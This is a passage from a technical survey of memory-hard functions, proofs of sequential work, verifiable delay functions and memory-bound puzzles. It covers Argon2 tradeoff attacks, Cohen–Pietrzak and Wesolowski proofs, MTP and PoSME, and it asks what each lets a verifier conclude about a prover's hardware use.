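| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.93 | 1.4 |
| 1/4 | 20.2 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 1/5 | 344 | 10.3 | 2.1 | 33 |
| 1/6 | 4,660 | 17 | 2.8 | 270 |
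| 1/7 | about 262,000 | 27 | 3.9 | 9,700 |

Suppose an honest prover holds 2 gibibytes for one second, which gives a space-time product of 2 gibibyte-seconds. A prover who keeps half the table holds 1 gibibyte for 1.5 seconds, and the product falls to 1.5. A prover who keeps a quarter of the table holds half a gibibyte for 5.5 seconds, and the product rises to 2.75, before counting the extra cores.

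Halving the memory gives the lowest product in the table, 0.75 times the honest prover's, a saving by a factor of 1.33. In the RFC, Biryukov and colleagues still give 1.33 as the best tradeoff known against Argon2d. A prover who keeps less than about a third of the memory has a higher product than the honest prover. One sentence in the design paper puts this break-even point at a quarter, but the paper's figures don't support that. scrypt has no break-even point, since its product stays about the same however little memory the prover keeps.

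For a verifier that times the prover, the running time matters more than the product. A prover that stores half the table takes 1.5 times as long as an honest one on the same hardware. The verifier can detect this only if it knows the honest running time to well within 50%. A prover whose cores mix blocks 1.5 times as fast as the verifier assumes could use half the memory and still answer on time. With a seventh of the memory, the delay is hard to hide, and the prover would also need thousands of cores, though a data centre may well have them.

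The running-time column doesn't apply to Argon2i, because those penalties assume that the prover has to wait for missing blocks, and an Argon2i prover doesn't. The cost is instead the remaining memory plus the chip area of the extra cores. The designers found that three-pass Argon2i with a third of the memory took about 16,000 times the computation. At their estimate of 0.1 square millimetres per core, 16,000 cores would take up around 1,600 square millimetres, compared with 550 for a gigabyte of memory. They concluded that an attacker could reduce the product by a factor of three at most.

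### Attacks on the data-independent variant

That conclusion covered only the attacks the designers had tried. In *Efficiently Computing Data-Independent Memory-Hard Functions*, Alwen and Blocki (2016) introduced an attack on graphs that are not depth-robust. A 2017 poster, *Attacking Data Independent Memory Hard Functions*, outlines how the attack works on Argon2i.

The attacker first finds a set S of blocks whose removal leaves no dependent path longer than d. It always keeps S and alternates between two phases. In a light phase it computes the next g blocks, keeping only S and whatever those g steps will read. In a balloon phase it recovers all the blocks it has discarded, so that it can choose the ones it needs for the next light phase. This takes huge parallelism and briefly fills the memory, but it is over in d rounds because no missing path is longer than that. For n blocks, the cumulative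 costs are of the following order:

light phases: n × |S|

balloon phases: d × n² / g

For example, a version of Argon2i with uniform addresses and a gibibyte of memory has about a million blocks. The attacker divides them into 32 layers of 32,768 consecutive blocks. S contains every 32nd block, plus every block whose randomly chosen read falls in its own layer. With S removed, a path can pass through at most 31 blocks in a layer before moving to a later one. No path is longer than about 1,000 blocks, so the attacker can rebuild the whole table in about 1,000 rounds, compared with a million for an honest prover. In general, S has order n^0.75 × log n blocks and the path-length bound d is √n, which gives a cumulative complexity of order n^1.75 × log n.

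A single copy still needs nearly the full memory during its balloon phases, so running many copies with those phases staggered is what saves memory, as in the earlier example of a job that needs a lot of memory for only one step.

Later papers narrowed the range of possible costs. Alwen and colleagues applied the attack recursively and proved the first lower bounds for Argon2i. The current indexing rule, introduced in version 1.2, turned out to be stronger than the uniform rule. *On the Depth-Robustness and Cumulative Pebbling Cost of Argon2i* (Blocki and Zhou, 2017) almost settled the cost of Argon2i under the current rule.

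| Function | Proven lower bound | Best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Argon2i, uniform addresses | n^1.67 | n^1.71 |
| Argon2i, current rule | n^1.75 | n^1.77 |

The bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Blocki and Zhou showed that if an attacker deletes e blocks from the current version's graph, a path of about n³/e³ blocks remains. They then considered a prover that holds about n^0.75 blocks for most of the n rounds, which brings its cumulative memory use to n^1.75. If the prover lets its memory fall below that level, it has to rebuild part of the graph about n^0.25 times, and each rebuild adds about n^1.5, so the total is again n^1.75.

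The highest cost a function can impose on an attacker is close to n², so the attack gains a factor of about n^0.23. For a million blocks that would be about 25, but this estimate omits constant factors, which matter at that size. In *Towards Practical Attacks on Argon2i and Balloon Hashing*, Alwen and Blocki (2016) simulated the attack on randomly generated instances of practical size, and it still worked with limits on the attacker's parallelism and memory bandwidth. They found that Argon2i needs more than 10 passes to defeat the attack, whereas the draft specification at the time described six as the "paranoid" setting. They also criticised the draft's procedure for choosing settings because it tended to lead users to ones vulnerable to the attack.

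Blocki and colleagues mention that researchers have debated whether such a complicated attack is practical, and they knew of nobody who had built it into a custom chip. This is less reassuring for a verifier than for someone storing passwords, because the operator of a large data centre already has the parallel hardware.

### Why one pass is weaker, and how designers responded

A simpler attack, discarding each block after its last use, works well on a single pass. Under the uniform rule, the chance that no later step picks block i out of n is about i/n, so about half of all blocks are useless once the next step has used them. A prover running Argon2i knows in advance when it will last need each block, so it can discard them all on time without recomputing any. A prover running Argon2d has just as many useless blocks but can't tell which they are.

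A second pass makes this harder because each new block also depends on the old block in the same position. The prover can no longer permanently discard a block just because no random read will use it.

Biryukov and colleagues list the best reductions in the space-time product that they know of:

| Variant | Passes | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Argon2i | 1 or 2 | 5 |
| Argon2i, 1 GiB | 3 | 3 |
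| Argon2i, 1 GiB | 4 | 2.5 |
| Argon2i, 1 GiB | 6 | 2 |
| Argon2id | 1 | 2.1 |
| Argon2id | several | 1.33 |
| Argon2d | any number | 1.33 |

The factor of 5 comes from a low-storage attack by Boneh, Corrigan-Gibbs and Schechter, and the lower Argon2i figures come from Alwen and Blocki's attack. For three or more passes of Argon2i, the factor grows by about 0.5 each time the memory doubles. If that trend continued, the factor for three passes would reach 6 at 64 gibibytes, which is most of an H100's memory.

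It is less clear how many passes would stop the attack altogether. Under the RFC's rule, the number must be more than 26 less than the binary logarithm of the memory size, but the RFC doesn't give a unit for that size. If the unit is bytes, five passes would be enough for a gibibyte, which contradicts both the factor of 2 at six passes and Alwen and Blocki's threshold of more than 10.

Extra passes also take time, so if the time is fixed, each added pass reduces the amount of memory that can be filled. For these reasons, the RFC recommends about three passes for Argon2i but only one for Argon2d and Argon2id, where a larger memory hinders an attacker more than a second pass would. A verifier with a fixed time slot must also choose between more passes and more memory.

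The designers also responded by recommending Argon2id in place of Argon2i. Alwen and colleagues instead tried to repair the data-independent design. Their function, DRSample, keeps Argon2i's code but changes the indexing rule. It first picks a distance range at random (say 8 to 16 blocks back, or 1,024 to 2,048), with short and long ranges equally likely, and then picks a block within that range. The resulting graph has nearly the greatest possible depth-robustness, and the modified code ran about as fast as the original. In their tests, DRSample resisted every attack significantly better than Argon2i.

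But those tests appear to have left out the low-storage attack. When Blocki and colleagues tried it, the ranking reversed, and DRSample was more vulnerable to known attacks than Argon2i at every practical size, up to 16 gibibytes. Many of DRSample's reads go back only a short distance, so a prover who knows the schedule can discard most blocks soon after computing them. The attack needs no parallel hardware and is easy to program. To stop it, Blocki and colleagues propose adding a second half to DRSample with a different reading order.

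### What a correct Argon2 output tells a verifier

A verifier that receives the correct tag for a fresh seed can be confident that someone ran this function with these settings after the seed was sent, because nobody knows a way to get the tag without doing the computation.

The verifier can also estimate the smallest space-time product the prover could have used. If the known attacks are the best possible, computing an Argon2d answer takes at least three-quarters of the honest space-time product, though no proof supports a figure this high. Blocki and Zhou gave evidence that data-dependent Argon2 resists large memory savings. If the prover stores e of the n blocks, answering a random read into an Argon2i graph should often take about n³/e³ steps, compared with about n/e for scrypt. With one block in 32 stored, that is about 33,000 steps for Argon2i and 32 for scrypt, ignoring constants and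 logarithms. They left a formal proof to future work.

Blocki and Holman have since proved a weaker statement about Argon2id. For a table of N blocks, the prover either holds on the order of N^0.75 blocks in memory for on the order of N steps, or has a total memory use, summed over all steps, on the order of N^2.1 blocks. At the recommended 2 gibibytes, and again ignoring constants, N^0.75 is about 55,000 blocks, or 54 mebibytes, and N^2.1 is only about four times N². The proof therefore doesn't come close to showing that the prover held 2 gibibytes, and the designers' table shows that a prover can manage with less.

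The tag is no proof of elapsed time either, since a prover with faster mixing circuits finishes the same chain of steps sooner.

Finally, the verifier needs the correct tag to check an answer, and can get it only by running Argon2 with the same settings. By the designers' benchmarks, four threads on their laptop processor would fill 2 gibibytes in about 0.7 seconds. Checking one answer from each of the 4,000 H100s in the example would take that laptop about 50 minutes. If the machines solved puzzles continuously for ninety days, checking all the answers would take as much computation as producing them, unless the prover also supplied a proof that the verifier could check by sampling.

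## Make the sequential work cheap to check

A verifier doesn't have to rerun every puzzle if the prover first commits to all the intermediate results of the computation. The verifier then picks a few at random for the prover to reveal, and recomputes only those.

### Commit first, then open a sample

Provers usually commit to the intermediate results with a Merkle tree. The prover hashes the results in pairs, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. Sending the root binds the prover to the whole list, because changing any entry would change the root unless the prover could find two inputs with the same hash. To open one entry later, the prover sends the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, which comes to 20 hashes for a list of a million entries. The verifier recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches the one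 sent earlier.

Suppose the prover skipped a share a of the steps and made up their entries. A random check misses them with probability 1 − a, so t independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − a)^t. The table gives the number of checks needed to catch the prover 99% of the time.

| Share missing | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

The length of the computation doesn't appear in the formula, so 459 checks do as well for a trillion steps as for a million.

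However, a prover can save almost all of the computing time by faking a tiny share of the work. In a plain chain of a million hashes, it can make up 99 evenly spaced values and compute the resulting 100 pieces in parallel, which takes 10,000 rounds instead of a million. Only about one entry in 10,000 is wrong, so this prover would pass 459 random checks more than 95% of the time.

*Publicly verifiable proofs of sequential work* (Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan, 2013) solved this problem by replacing the chain with a depth-robust graph. A prover that makes up many labels will almost certainly fail a check, and one that makes up only a few must still have computed a long path of correct labels one after another. But an honest prover has to store the labels of the entire graph.

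### Cohen and Pietrzak's proof, step by step

Cohen and Pietrzak found a much simpler graph, in which the nodes of the Merkle tree are also the steps of the computation. The smallest interesting case has four leaves and seven nodes. The prover computes the labels in this order:

| Step | Node | Labels that go into the hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | leaf 1 | none |
| 2 | leaf 2 | leaf 1 |
| 3 | left parent | leaf 1, leaf 2 |
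| 4 | leaf 3 | left parent |
| 5 | leaf 4 | left parent, leaf 3 |
| 6 | right parent | leaf 3, leaf 4 |
| 7 | root | left parent, right parent |

Every hash also takes in the verifier's seed and the node's position. From step 2 onwards, each row needs the label from the row above, so the seven hashes form a single chain. The full protocol has four stages:

1. **Label the graph.** The verifier sends a fresh random seed, and the prover computes all the labels.
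2. **Commit.** The prover sends the root's label, which already commits it to all the others.
3. **Derive the challenges.** The verifier picks t leaves at random. If there is no verifier present to pick them, the prover gets them by hashing the root.
4. **Open the paths.** For each chosen leaf, the prover sends its label and the neighbouring label at each level up to the root.

To open leaf 4, for example, the prover sends the labels of leaf 4, leaf 3 and the left parent. The verifier recomputes the label of leaf 4 from the other two labels. It then computes the right parent from leaves 3 and 4, computes the root from the two parents, and compares the result with the root it received in stage 2.

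Suppose the prover makes up the left parent's label to work on both halves of the tree at the same time. This saves three of the seven steps. But the path from leaf 1 or leaf 2 to the root passes through the made-up label, so each random check has an even chance of exposing it. Cohen and Pietrzak proved that, in general, the more steps a made-up label saves, the more leaves lie below it. A prover that computes at most (1 − a)N of the N hashes in sequence passes t checks with probability at most (1 − a)^t, plus a negligible amount. The table of checks above therefore applies to skipped sequential steps.

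A prover that derives its own challenges can discard an unlucky root, change something small and try again, so a 1% chance of escaping detection is too high. Cohen and Pietrzak suggest 150 checks in that case. A prover that skips a fifth of the steps then has less than one chance in 300 trillion of passing on each attempt. For a computation of about two trillion steps, the proof is less than 200 kilobytes, and the verifier computes about 6,000 hashes. A verifier that is timing the prover can pick the challenges itself and use fewer, and it can stop the clock when the root arrives, before the prover opens any leaves.

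The prover can label the graph for those two trillion steps with about 1.3 kilobytes of memory. With so little memory, it would have to repeat the whole computation to open the leaves. Storing the top half of the tree's levels, which takes about 70 megabytes, reduces this extra work to less than a thousandth of the original computation. Cohen and Pietrzak regarded the low memory use as an improvement on the 2013 design.

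### Delay functions with a single correct answer

A prover can produce many valid Cohen–Pietrzak proofs for the same seed. For example, if it makes up one leaf, it gets a different root and will almost certainly still pass. This is harmless when the verifier only wants to know how many steps the prover took. But if the output also decides a lottery or becomes the next seed, the prover can compute several outputs and pick the one it prefers.

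A verifiable delay function has one correct output for each input. *On Verifiable Delay Functions from Time-Lock Puzzles* (Abusalah, Azari and colleagues, 2025) states two security requirements. Sequentiality means parallel processors don't help anyone compute the output sooner, and soundness means nobody can produce a valid proof for a wrong output.

The best-known designs build on a puzzle that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. Let N be the product of two large secret primes. The prover starts from a number x, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by N, and repeats this T times to get

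y = x^(2^T) mod N

Nobody knows a faster way to get the result of the T squarings without the two prime factors of N, but with them it is easy. Take N = 7 × 11 = 77, x = 3 and T = 10. Squaring ten times, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, gives 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9 and finally 4. Someone who knows the primes can instead calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and divide 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4. They then need only 3^4 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. Real moduli have about 600 digits.

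A verifier without the primes would seem to need all T squarings to check y. Pietrzak and Wesolowski independently found ways to avoid this.

Pietrzak (2019), in *Simple Verifiable Delay Functions*, has the prover send the halfway value μ. The verifier now has two shorter claims to check: that T/2 squarings lead from x to μ, and that T/2 squarings lead from μ to y. It picks a random number r and merges them into a single claim, that T/2 squarings lead from x′ to y′, where

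x′ = x^r × μ and y′ = μ^r × y

If y was wrong, the merged claim is almost certainly false too, whatever μ the prover sent. After 40 halvings, a claim about a trillion squarings is reduced to a claim about a single squaring, which the verifier checks directly. The whole check takes about 12,000 multiplications.

In the design of Wesolowski (2020), in *Efficient Verifiable Delay Functions*, the verifier waits for y and then picks a large random prime ℓ. The prover divides 2^T by ℓ, which gives a quotient q and a remainder r, and sends π = x^q. The verifier can find r quickly by itself, and it accepts if

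π^ℓ × x^r = y (mod N)

An honest answer passes because ℓq + r = 2^T. In the small example with ℓ = 5, the division is 1,024 = 5 × 204 + 4, so π is the remainder when 3^204 is divided by 77, which is 15. The verifier then computes 15^5 × 3^4, which becomes 1 × 4 after taking remainders and matches y. To pass with a wrong y, a prover would have to find the ℓ-th root of a number it fixed before it knew ℓ. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible without knowing the primes.

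Either way, a prover that learns the prime factors of N can skip the delay. Several parties can generate N jointly so that none of them learns its factors, which is safe unless all of them collude. Wesolowski prefers class groups of imaginary quadratic fields. These are number systems that anyone can choose at random in public, and nobody knows how to compute their equivalent of the secret factors. According to *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency* (2026), whoever deploys such a function must explain why no party kept a trapdoor (secret information that makes the computation easy).

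An inspectorate could also generate N itself, keep the primes, and use them to check every answer without a proof. But this would convince only the inspectorate, because another state couldn't tell whether the operator had spent weeks squaring or the inspectorate had used the primes to compute the answers quickly.

| | Cohen and Pietrzak | Pietrzak | Wesolowski |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | hash | squaring | squaring |
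| Single valid output | no | yes | yes |
| Setup | none | modulus with unknown factors, or class group | modulus with unknown factors, or class group |
| Main assumptions | hash behaves like a random oracle | no shortcut for squaring | no shortcut for squaring; roots hard to extract |
| Proof size for one to two trillion steps | under 200 KB | 10 KB | 0.25 KB |

Cryptographers have proved that no verifiable delay function can rest on a random oracle alone, so a unique output requires some additional assumption, which can fail. Three other candidates, Sloth++, Veedo and MinRoot, assume that raising a number to a large power in a finite field takes a certain number of sequential multiplications. Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues (2024) showed that parallel processors can do it with less delay. A large quantum computer would also break the squaring designs, whereas researchers have proved Cohen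 and Pietrzak's scheme secure against quantum provers. Cohen and Pietrzak's scheme therefore seems better for a verifier that sends fresh seeds and only wants to count steps, despite its larger proofs.

### Steps are not seconds

These proofs certify a number of consecutive steps. Cohen and Pietrzak's scheme certifies consecutive hashes, and the squaring designs certify consecutive squarings if the prover has no trapdoor. Cryptographers often describe the proofs as measuring time. Abusalah, Kamath and colleagues, for instance, write that a proof of sequential work serves as evidence that T units of time have passed since the prover received its input. That is correct only if the unit is one step on the prover's machine.

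Wesolowski's security definition measures time in units of δ, the time that one squaring takes, and he considers precise timing unlikely without trusted hardware. To convert squarings into seconds, a verifier has to assume a top speed for the prover's hardware.

These proofs also don't certify memory use. A prover can do all the squarings while holding a single 256-byte number. Preparing the proof quickly takes more memory, but Pietrzak puts the amount at no more than 8 megabytes for a trillion squarings. Even the 70 megabytes for Cohen and Pietrzak's scheme would be less than a thousandth of an H100's memory.

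### Merkle Tree Proof

Biryukov and Khovratovich (2016), in *Egalitarian computing (MTP 1.2)*, applied the method of committing and sampling to a memory-hard function. They designed their scheme, Merkle Tree Proof or MTP, for cryptocurrencies, where thousands of computers have to check each proof and none of them should need much memory to do so. The prover does the following:

1. It fills 2 gigabytes of memory, about two million blocks, with one pass of Argon2d.
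2. It builds a Merkle tree over the blocks.
3. It chooses a number called a nonce. The root and the nonce determine which block to visit first, and the contents of the blocks visited so far determine the next one, for 70 blocks in all.
4. For each visited block, it opens the two earlier blocks from which Argon2d computes it.

The verifier recomputes the 70 blocks and checks the openings. In mining, the prover repeats the third step with new nonces until the final hash ends in enough zeros, so the time it takes to solve the puzzle depends on chance.

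To check one answer from each of the 4,000 H100s in the earlier example, the verifier would recompute 280,000 blocks instead of more than eight billion. Each proof is shorter than a megabyte, and Biryukov and Khovratovich report that a prover can start producing proofs in less than a second.

In the original version, the verifier never checked that the table came from its own seed, so a prover could resend an old proof. In a timed test, that would let the prover meet any deadline. The fix is for the prover to also open the first block, which the verifier can compute from the seed.

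### How made-up blocks weakened it

Biryukov and Khovratovich considered two ways to cheat. A prover that stores fewer blocks has to recompute the missing ones, which takes much more computation under Argon2d. A prover that fakes a share a of the blocks passes 70 checks with probability (1 − a)^70, so it has to keep trying new nonces. They assumed that a prover doing both would face both penalties in full. On that assumption, a prover that stored about 1/3,000 of the memory and faked one block in 20 would need about ten million times as much computation as an honest prover.

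In 2017 Dinur and Nadler showed that a cheating prover needs only about 170 times an honest prover's computation. Argon2d takes each address from the previous block, so a prover that makes up a block can search for one that steers the following steps towards blocks it has kept. Dinur and Nadler's prover makes up every twentieth block this way. For each made-up block, it stores only a short number that records where the search ended, and it rebuilds the block from that number. All the stored data fits into less than a megabyte, compared with 2 gigabytes for an honest prover.

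Biryukov and Khovratovich relied on the penalties for Argon2d, but the cheating prover was computing a different and much weaker function. Its chip area multiplied by time, the measure they used, was 113 times lower than an honest prover's.

Finding suitable blocks takes up to 2^64 computations, which Dinur and Nadler considered feasible for a motivated attacker. The prover does this only once, before it receives any seed. Even with only 2^48 computations, which they call trivial, cheating would take less than one-sixtieth of the resources that honest work takes.

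The attack also relies on retries. A prover that makes up one block in 20 passes 70 random checks less than 3% of the time, but in mining it can try another nonce. A verifier that picked the 70 blocks itself after receiving the root would usually catch this prover. This check wouldn't be enough alone, because a prover that spent longer on preparation could make up fewer blocks.

Biryukov and Khovratovich revised the scheme in late 2017 to withstand the attack. The function that mixes blocks now depends on the seed, which should make blocks prepared in advance useless. But they did not formally prove the scheme secure against a prover that can make up blocks.

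### A version with a proof

Dinur and Nadler thought the most reasonable remedy was a data-independent function, because made-up blocks can't change the order in which it reads blocks. They left open whether this would be enough. A prover might, for example, choose a made-up block so that another block becomes an exact copy of one it already holds, and then store only one copy.

In *Provably Memory-Hard Proofs of Work With Memory-Easy Verification*, Blocki and Smearsoll (2025) proved that the MTP framework is sound in the parallel random oracle model when it uses a data-independent function whose graph is sufficiently depth-robust.

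*Memory-Hard Proofs of Work* (2025), a poster on the result, defines soundness in terms of cumulative memory complexity. A scheme is (ε, C)-sound if a prover has a probability of at most ε of producing a valid proof while keeping its cumulative memory complexity at or below C. This definition covers every strategy, including making up blocks, not just the tradeoffs that designers have thought to test.

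The proof considers the graph after the prover has finished. It colours a node green if its label follows correctly from its parents' labels, and red if the prover made the label up. A prover with many red nodes would almost certainly fail the random checks, so we can assume there are few. Because the reading order is fixed, a red node can't redirect any arrows, so at worst it drops out of the graph. A depth-robust graph is still hard to pebble after losing a few nodes. Blocki and Smearsoll use a compression argument similar to Alwen and Serbinenko's to show that the prover can't do better than pebbling by storing its data in a cleverer form.

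With DRSample as the function and a table of N blocks, any prover that produces a valid proof must, with high probability, have a cumulative memory cost of at least order

N² / log N

An honest prover needs only order N steps, and both the proof size and the verifier's work grow as a power of log N.

Blocki and Smearsoll also found lower limits on proof size. In this framework, a proof must be at least of order log² N / log log N in size for any data-independent function, and at least about N^0.32 for Argon2i. The Argon2i bound eventually grows much faster. For two million blocks, both expressions come to about 100, ignoring constants and further logarithms, so the growth rates alone give little reason to prefer one function over the other at that size.

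The constants also limit the main result. Blocki and colleagues found that the proven bound for DRSample itself holds only with a constant of about 7 × 10⁻⁶. If the constant here is no better, the theorem guarantees memory use of only about 1.5 million block-steps for two million blocks, where a block-step is one block held for one step. A prover that held a single block for two million steps would exceed that. The theorem rules out attacks like Dinur and Nadler's for large enough tables, but for a 2-gigabyte table the verifier would still have to judge security by the best attacks that cryptographers have found.

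The repaired scheme certifies the prover's total memory use over the computation, not the elapsed time or the memory in use at any one moment. Because the graph is depth-robust, the scheme should also show that the prover took a long chain of dependent steps, by the argument of Mahmoody and colleagues.

The repair also weakens a timed memory puzzle. The prover knows every address in advance, so it can request blocks long before it needs them, and memory latency no longer has to limit its speed. Condrey's PoSME keeps the addresses unpredictable but also checks only a sample of steps, so it needs its own argument that a prover can't use made-up blocks to steer later reads.

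## Make memory latency the limit on speed

Memory latency limits the speed of a timed puzzle only if each read has to wait for the previous one. Designers have tried to make memory access the bottleneck since 2003, originally to slow down spammers.

### Memory reads as postage

In 1992 Dwork and Naor proposed that every email from a stranger should come with proof of a few seconds' computation. An ordinary sender would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer would need a huge number of computers. HashCash, a later system, did this with hashing. However, a computation that takes seconds on a new PC can take minutes on a handheld device.

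Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (2003), in *Moderately Hard, Memory-Bound Functions*, looked for functions that most machines would evaluate at about the same speed, and turned to memory. In the journal version, *Moderately Hard, Memory-bound Functions* (2005), they explain why they chose latency. Among machines from the previous five years, memory latencies typically differed by a factor of no more than two, and almost always by less than four. Throughput varied more. They tested the idea on five machines, with running times here relative to the fastest:

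| Machine | Processor clock | Memory read | HashCash | Memory-bound function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 2.4 GHz | 0.19 µs | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Desktop | 1 GHz | 0.14 µs | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Laptop | 600 MHz | 0.25 µs | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Set-top box | 233 MHz | 0.23 µs | 13.0 | 4.1 |
| Handheld | 206 MHz | 0.59 µs | 17.5 | 4.5 |

In their scheme, the recipient picks a secret number, applies a function F to it 2,048 times (mixing in the step number each time), and sends the result with a checksum. The sender has to find the secret number. F is easy to compute forwards, but reversing it takes longer than a memory read, so the sender does best to tabulate F for all four million inputs and look up each backward step. Some values have several predecessors, so the sender has to search a branching tree, which takes about a million lookups on average.

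Dwork, Goldberg and Naor (2003) pointed out in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* that the sender doesn't need the table, a possibility Abadi and colleagues could not rule out. With known methods for reversing functions, the sender can prepare a smaller table that fits in the processor's cache and then reverse F with about four forward evaluations. As processors get faster, four evaluations will eventually take less time than one memory read, so Dwork and colleagues called these functions "ultimately CPU-bound".

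Dwork and colleagues proposed a random walk through a fixed table of four million random numbers. Each walk takes 2,048 reads, and each address depends on what the sender has read so far. The sender tries one walk after another until the final hash ends in enough zeros, and the recipient repeats only the successful walk. They proved a lower bound on the average number of reads the sender must make from main memory, which holds even if computation on cached data takes no time. On ten machines, running times varied by a factor of 4.6, compared with 43 for HashCash.

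The table had to be about twice as large as the largest caches of the day, and they warned that special hardware with a huge on-chip cache might defeat the function. *Microsoft publicly announces Penny Black PoW postage project* (Stewart, 2003) quotes a message in which Adam Back, who created HashCash, understood them to suggest that memory-bound functions might be more vulnerable to custom hardware than ordinary ones.

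A verifier could not use either function to measure how much time had passed, because a sender can explore several branches of the tree or several walks at once, so the reads overlap. The overlap hardly matters for spam, where the aim is to make each message take some work to send. Abadi and colleagues considered using memory-bound functions to keep a message secret until a set date, but had not found a version that could extend the work from a few seconds to years. Even with strictly sequential reads, a 4.5-fold difference in speed between machines would mean that an hour's work on one takes about 13 minutes on another.

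### When the reads don't have to wait

A puzzle can stop being latency-bound even if its rules don't change. This happened to Cuckoo Cycle, which John Tromp introduced in 2014 as a puzzle for cryptocurrencies. The solver has to find a loop of a given length in a huge random graph. Early solvers spent most of their time looking up nodes at random places in memory, so memory latency limited their speed.

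But these lookups didn't depend on one another. Within about a year there was a better method, which first sorts the graph's edges into batches that each concern a small region of memory, then works through one batch at a time. This replaces the scattered reads with long streams of data, so bandwidth becomes the limit. The puzzle was latency-bound only for the first algorithm people tried. So a benchmark showing that a program spends its time waiting for memory gives a verifier only weak evidence that the task itself is latency-bound, unless there is also a reason no other program could avoid the wait.

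In their 2017 work on bandwidth-hard functions, Ren and Devadas accepted bandwidth as the limit and focused on the energy used for each answer. Custom chips can compute hashes with far less energy than a CPU, but moving a byte to or from external memory takes them nearly as much energy as it takes a CPU. A function that forces a prover to move a lot of data therefore limits how much energy custom chips can save.

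A bandwidth-bound puzzle is a poor measure of elapsed time when the hardware is unknown. An H100 has about 15 times the memory bandwidth that researchers measured for a Xeon Max using DDR5, so it could finish such a puzzle much sooner. That difference could help show that an accelerator was present. Condrey (2026) aims for a smaller spread in *Proof of Sequential Memory Execution (PoSME)*, an Internet-Draft, which is a working document for the body that develops internet standards. The draft puts the advantage of custom hardware at 8 to 16 times for bandwidth-bound functions and roughly twofold for PoSME.

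### How PoSME works

Condrey's paper of April 2026 recommends a table of 2²⁴ blocks, about 17 million. Each block holds 32 bytes of data and a 32-byte "causal hash", which depends on every earlier write to that block. Together they take up one gibibyte. The prover fills the table from the seed and then performs 2²⁶ steps, about 67 million. Each step goes as follows:

1. Start with a value called the cursor, which is the previous step's transcript.
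2. Hash the cursor to get an address, read that block, and hash its contents into the cursor. Do this eight times.
3. Use the final cursor to choose one more block, and overwrite its data and causal hash with new values that depend on the old ones and on the cursor.
4. Update the root of a Merkle tree over the whole table.
5. Hash the old transcript, the step number, the cursor and the new root to get the next transcript.

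Since each step starts from the previous transcript, the reads form a single chain of about 537 million. The sorting trick that worked on Cuckoo Cycle does not work here because there is nothing to sort.

For the proof, the prover commits to the table's root after every step. A hash of this commitment and the final transcript then selects 128 steps. For each one, the prover opens the blocks that the step read and wrote. It also traces each block the step read to the earlier step that last wrote it, going back up to three generations in this way. Condrey estimates that the proof takes about 64 mebibytes and that a desktop computer can check it in 6 milliseconds. The time estimate leaves out recomputing the starting table's root from the seed. Filling the table takes the prover about four seconds, so with fresh seeds this recomputation would be most of the verifier's work.

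The theorem on forgery has a more serious problem. According to the theorem, a prover can get a wrong final transcript accepted only by finding two inputs with the same hash. The proof sketch relies on the verifier checking the first step at which the prover departs from the honest computation. But the verifier checks only a sample of the steps. Even counting all the earlier steps it traces back to, it checks at most about 75,000 of the 67 million, or roughly 0.1%, so it would probably miss any single wrong step. Cohen and Pietrzak proved how much sequential work a prover can skip before a sample of a given size is likely to catch it, but none of PoSME's theorems gives such a bound.

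### What a prover pays for keeping less

Let N be the number of blocks, K the number of steps, d the number of reads per step, and α the share of the table that the prover keeps. The write density, ρ = K/N, is the average number of times that the prover overwrites each block. Condrey's lower bound on the prover's work is

K × d × (1 + (1 − α)(2ρ + 1))

An honest prover's work is K × d. At the recommended write density of 4, rebuilding a missing block takes nine hashes, two for each of the four replayed writes and one for the final read. A prover that keeps no blocks misses on every read, so its work is 1 + 9 = 10 times the honest amount. A prover that keeps half the table misses on half its reads and does 5.5 times the honest amount.

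This tenfold penalty is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula assumes that the prover keeps the cursor from every step, which it needs to replay that step's write. At 32 bytes each, 2²⁶ cursors take up 2 gibibytes, twice as much as the table. (The April draft gives 512 mebibytes, which is an arithmetic error.) So the prover with "zero storage" isn't saving any memory. Condrey argues that keeping fewer cursors would only increase the work.

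The formula also counts a hash and a memory read as equal units of work, although by Condrey's figures a hash takes about 3 nanoseconds and a read about 50. Nine hashes in a row take about 27 nanoseconds. The formula also omits the time the prover would need to fetch the stored cursors. Ten times the work could therefore mean much less than ten times the delay, and a verifier can't use the formula to calculate how much less.

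A second theorem gives a much larger penalty. It bounds the number of blocks stored, S, multiplied by the number of hash evaluations, T:

S × T ≥ (α(1 − α) × d × W / ρ) × K²

where W = 1 + b + b² + … + b^ρ, and b = d(1 − α)

W is the work caused by one missing block. Suppose a prover keeps half the table. The step that wrote the missing block read eight blocks, and on average four of those are also missing, so b = 4. Each of these leads to four more, and so on for four generations, so W = 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 and the bound is about 171K². An honest prover stores K/4 blocks and does 8K units of work, so its product is 2K². Keeping half the table therefore appears to make the product about 85 times as large.

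The two results conflict. For the same prover, with half the table, the first formula gives 5.5 times the honest work and the second implies about 170 times. The first figure is lower because it assumes the prover has the old cursors and doesn't need to repeat the old reads. Condrey states the second theorem for any prover that stores a given share of the table, which would include one that also keeps the cursors. But even if we count the 2 gibibytes of cursors as storage, the first formula gives that prover a product of 27.5K², which is much worse than the honest 2K² but less than a sixth of the theorem's minimum. At best, the theorem covers only provers that discard their cursors.

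The proof sketches also assume that a prover stores whole blocks and rebuilds the others by replaying writes. The work calculated for this method then serves as a lower bound for every method. Proofs for scrypt and DEGSample were much harder to construct because they had to account for provers that may store combinations of values, which can save memory in less obvious ways. Condrey ran the full computation and found that the reads were spread almost perfectly evenly over the table. That supports the assumption that every block is equally likely to be read, but it doesn't show that replaying writes is the prover's best option.

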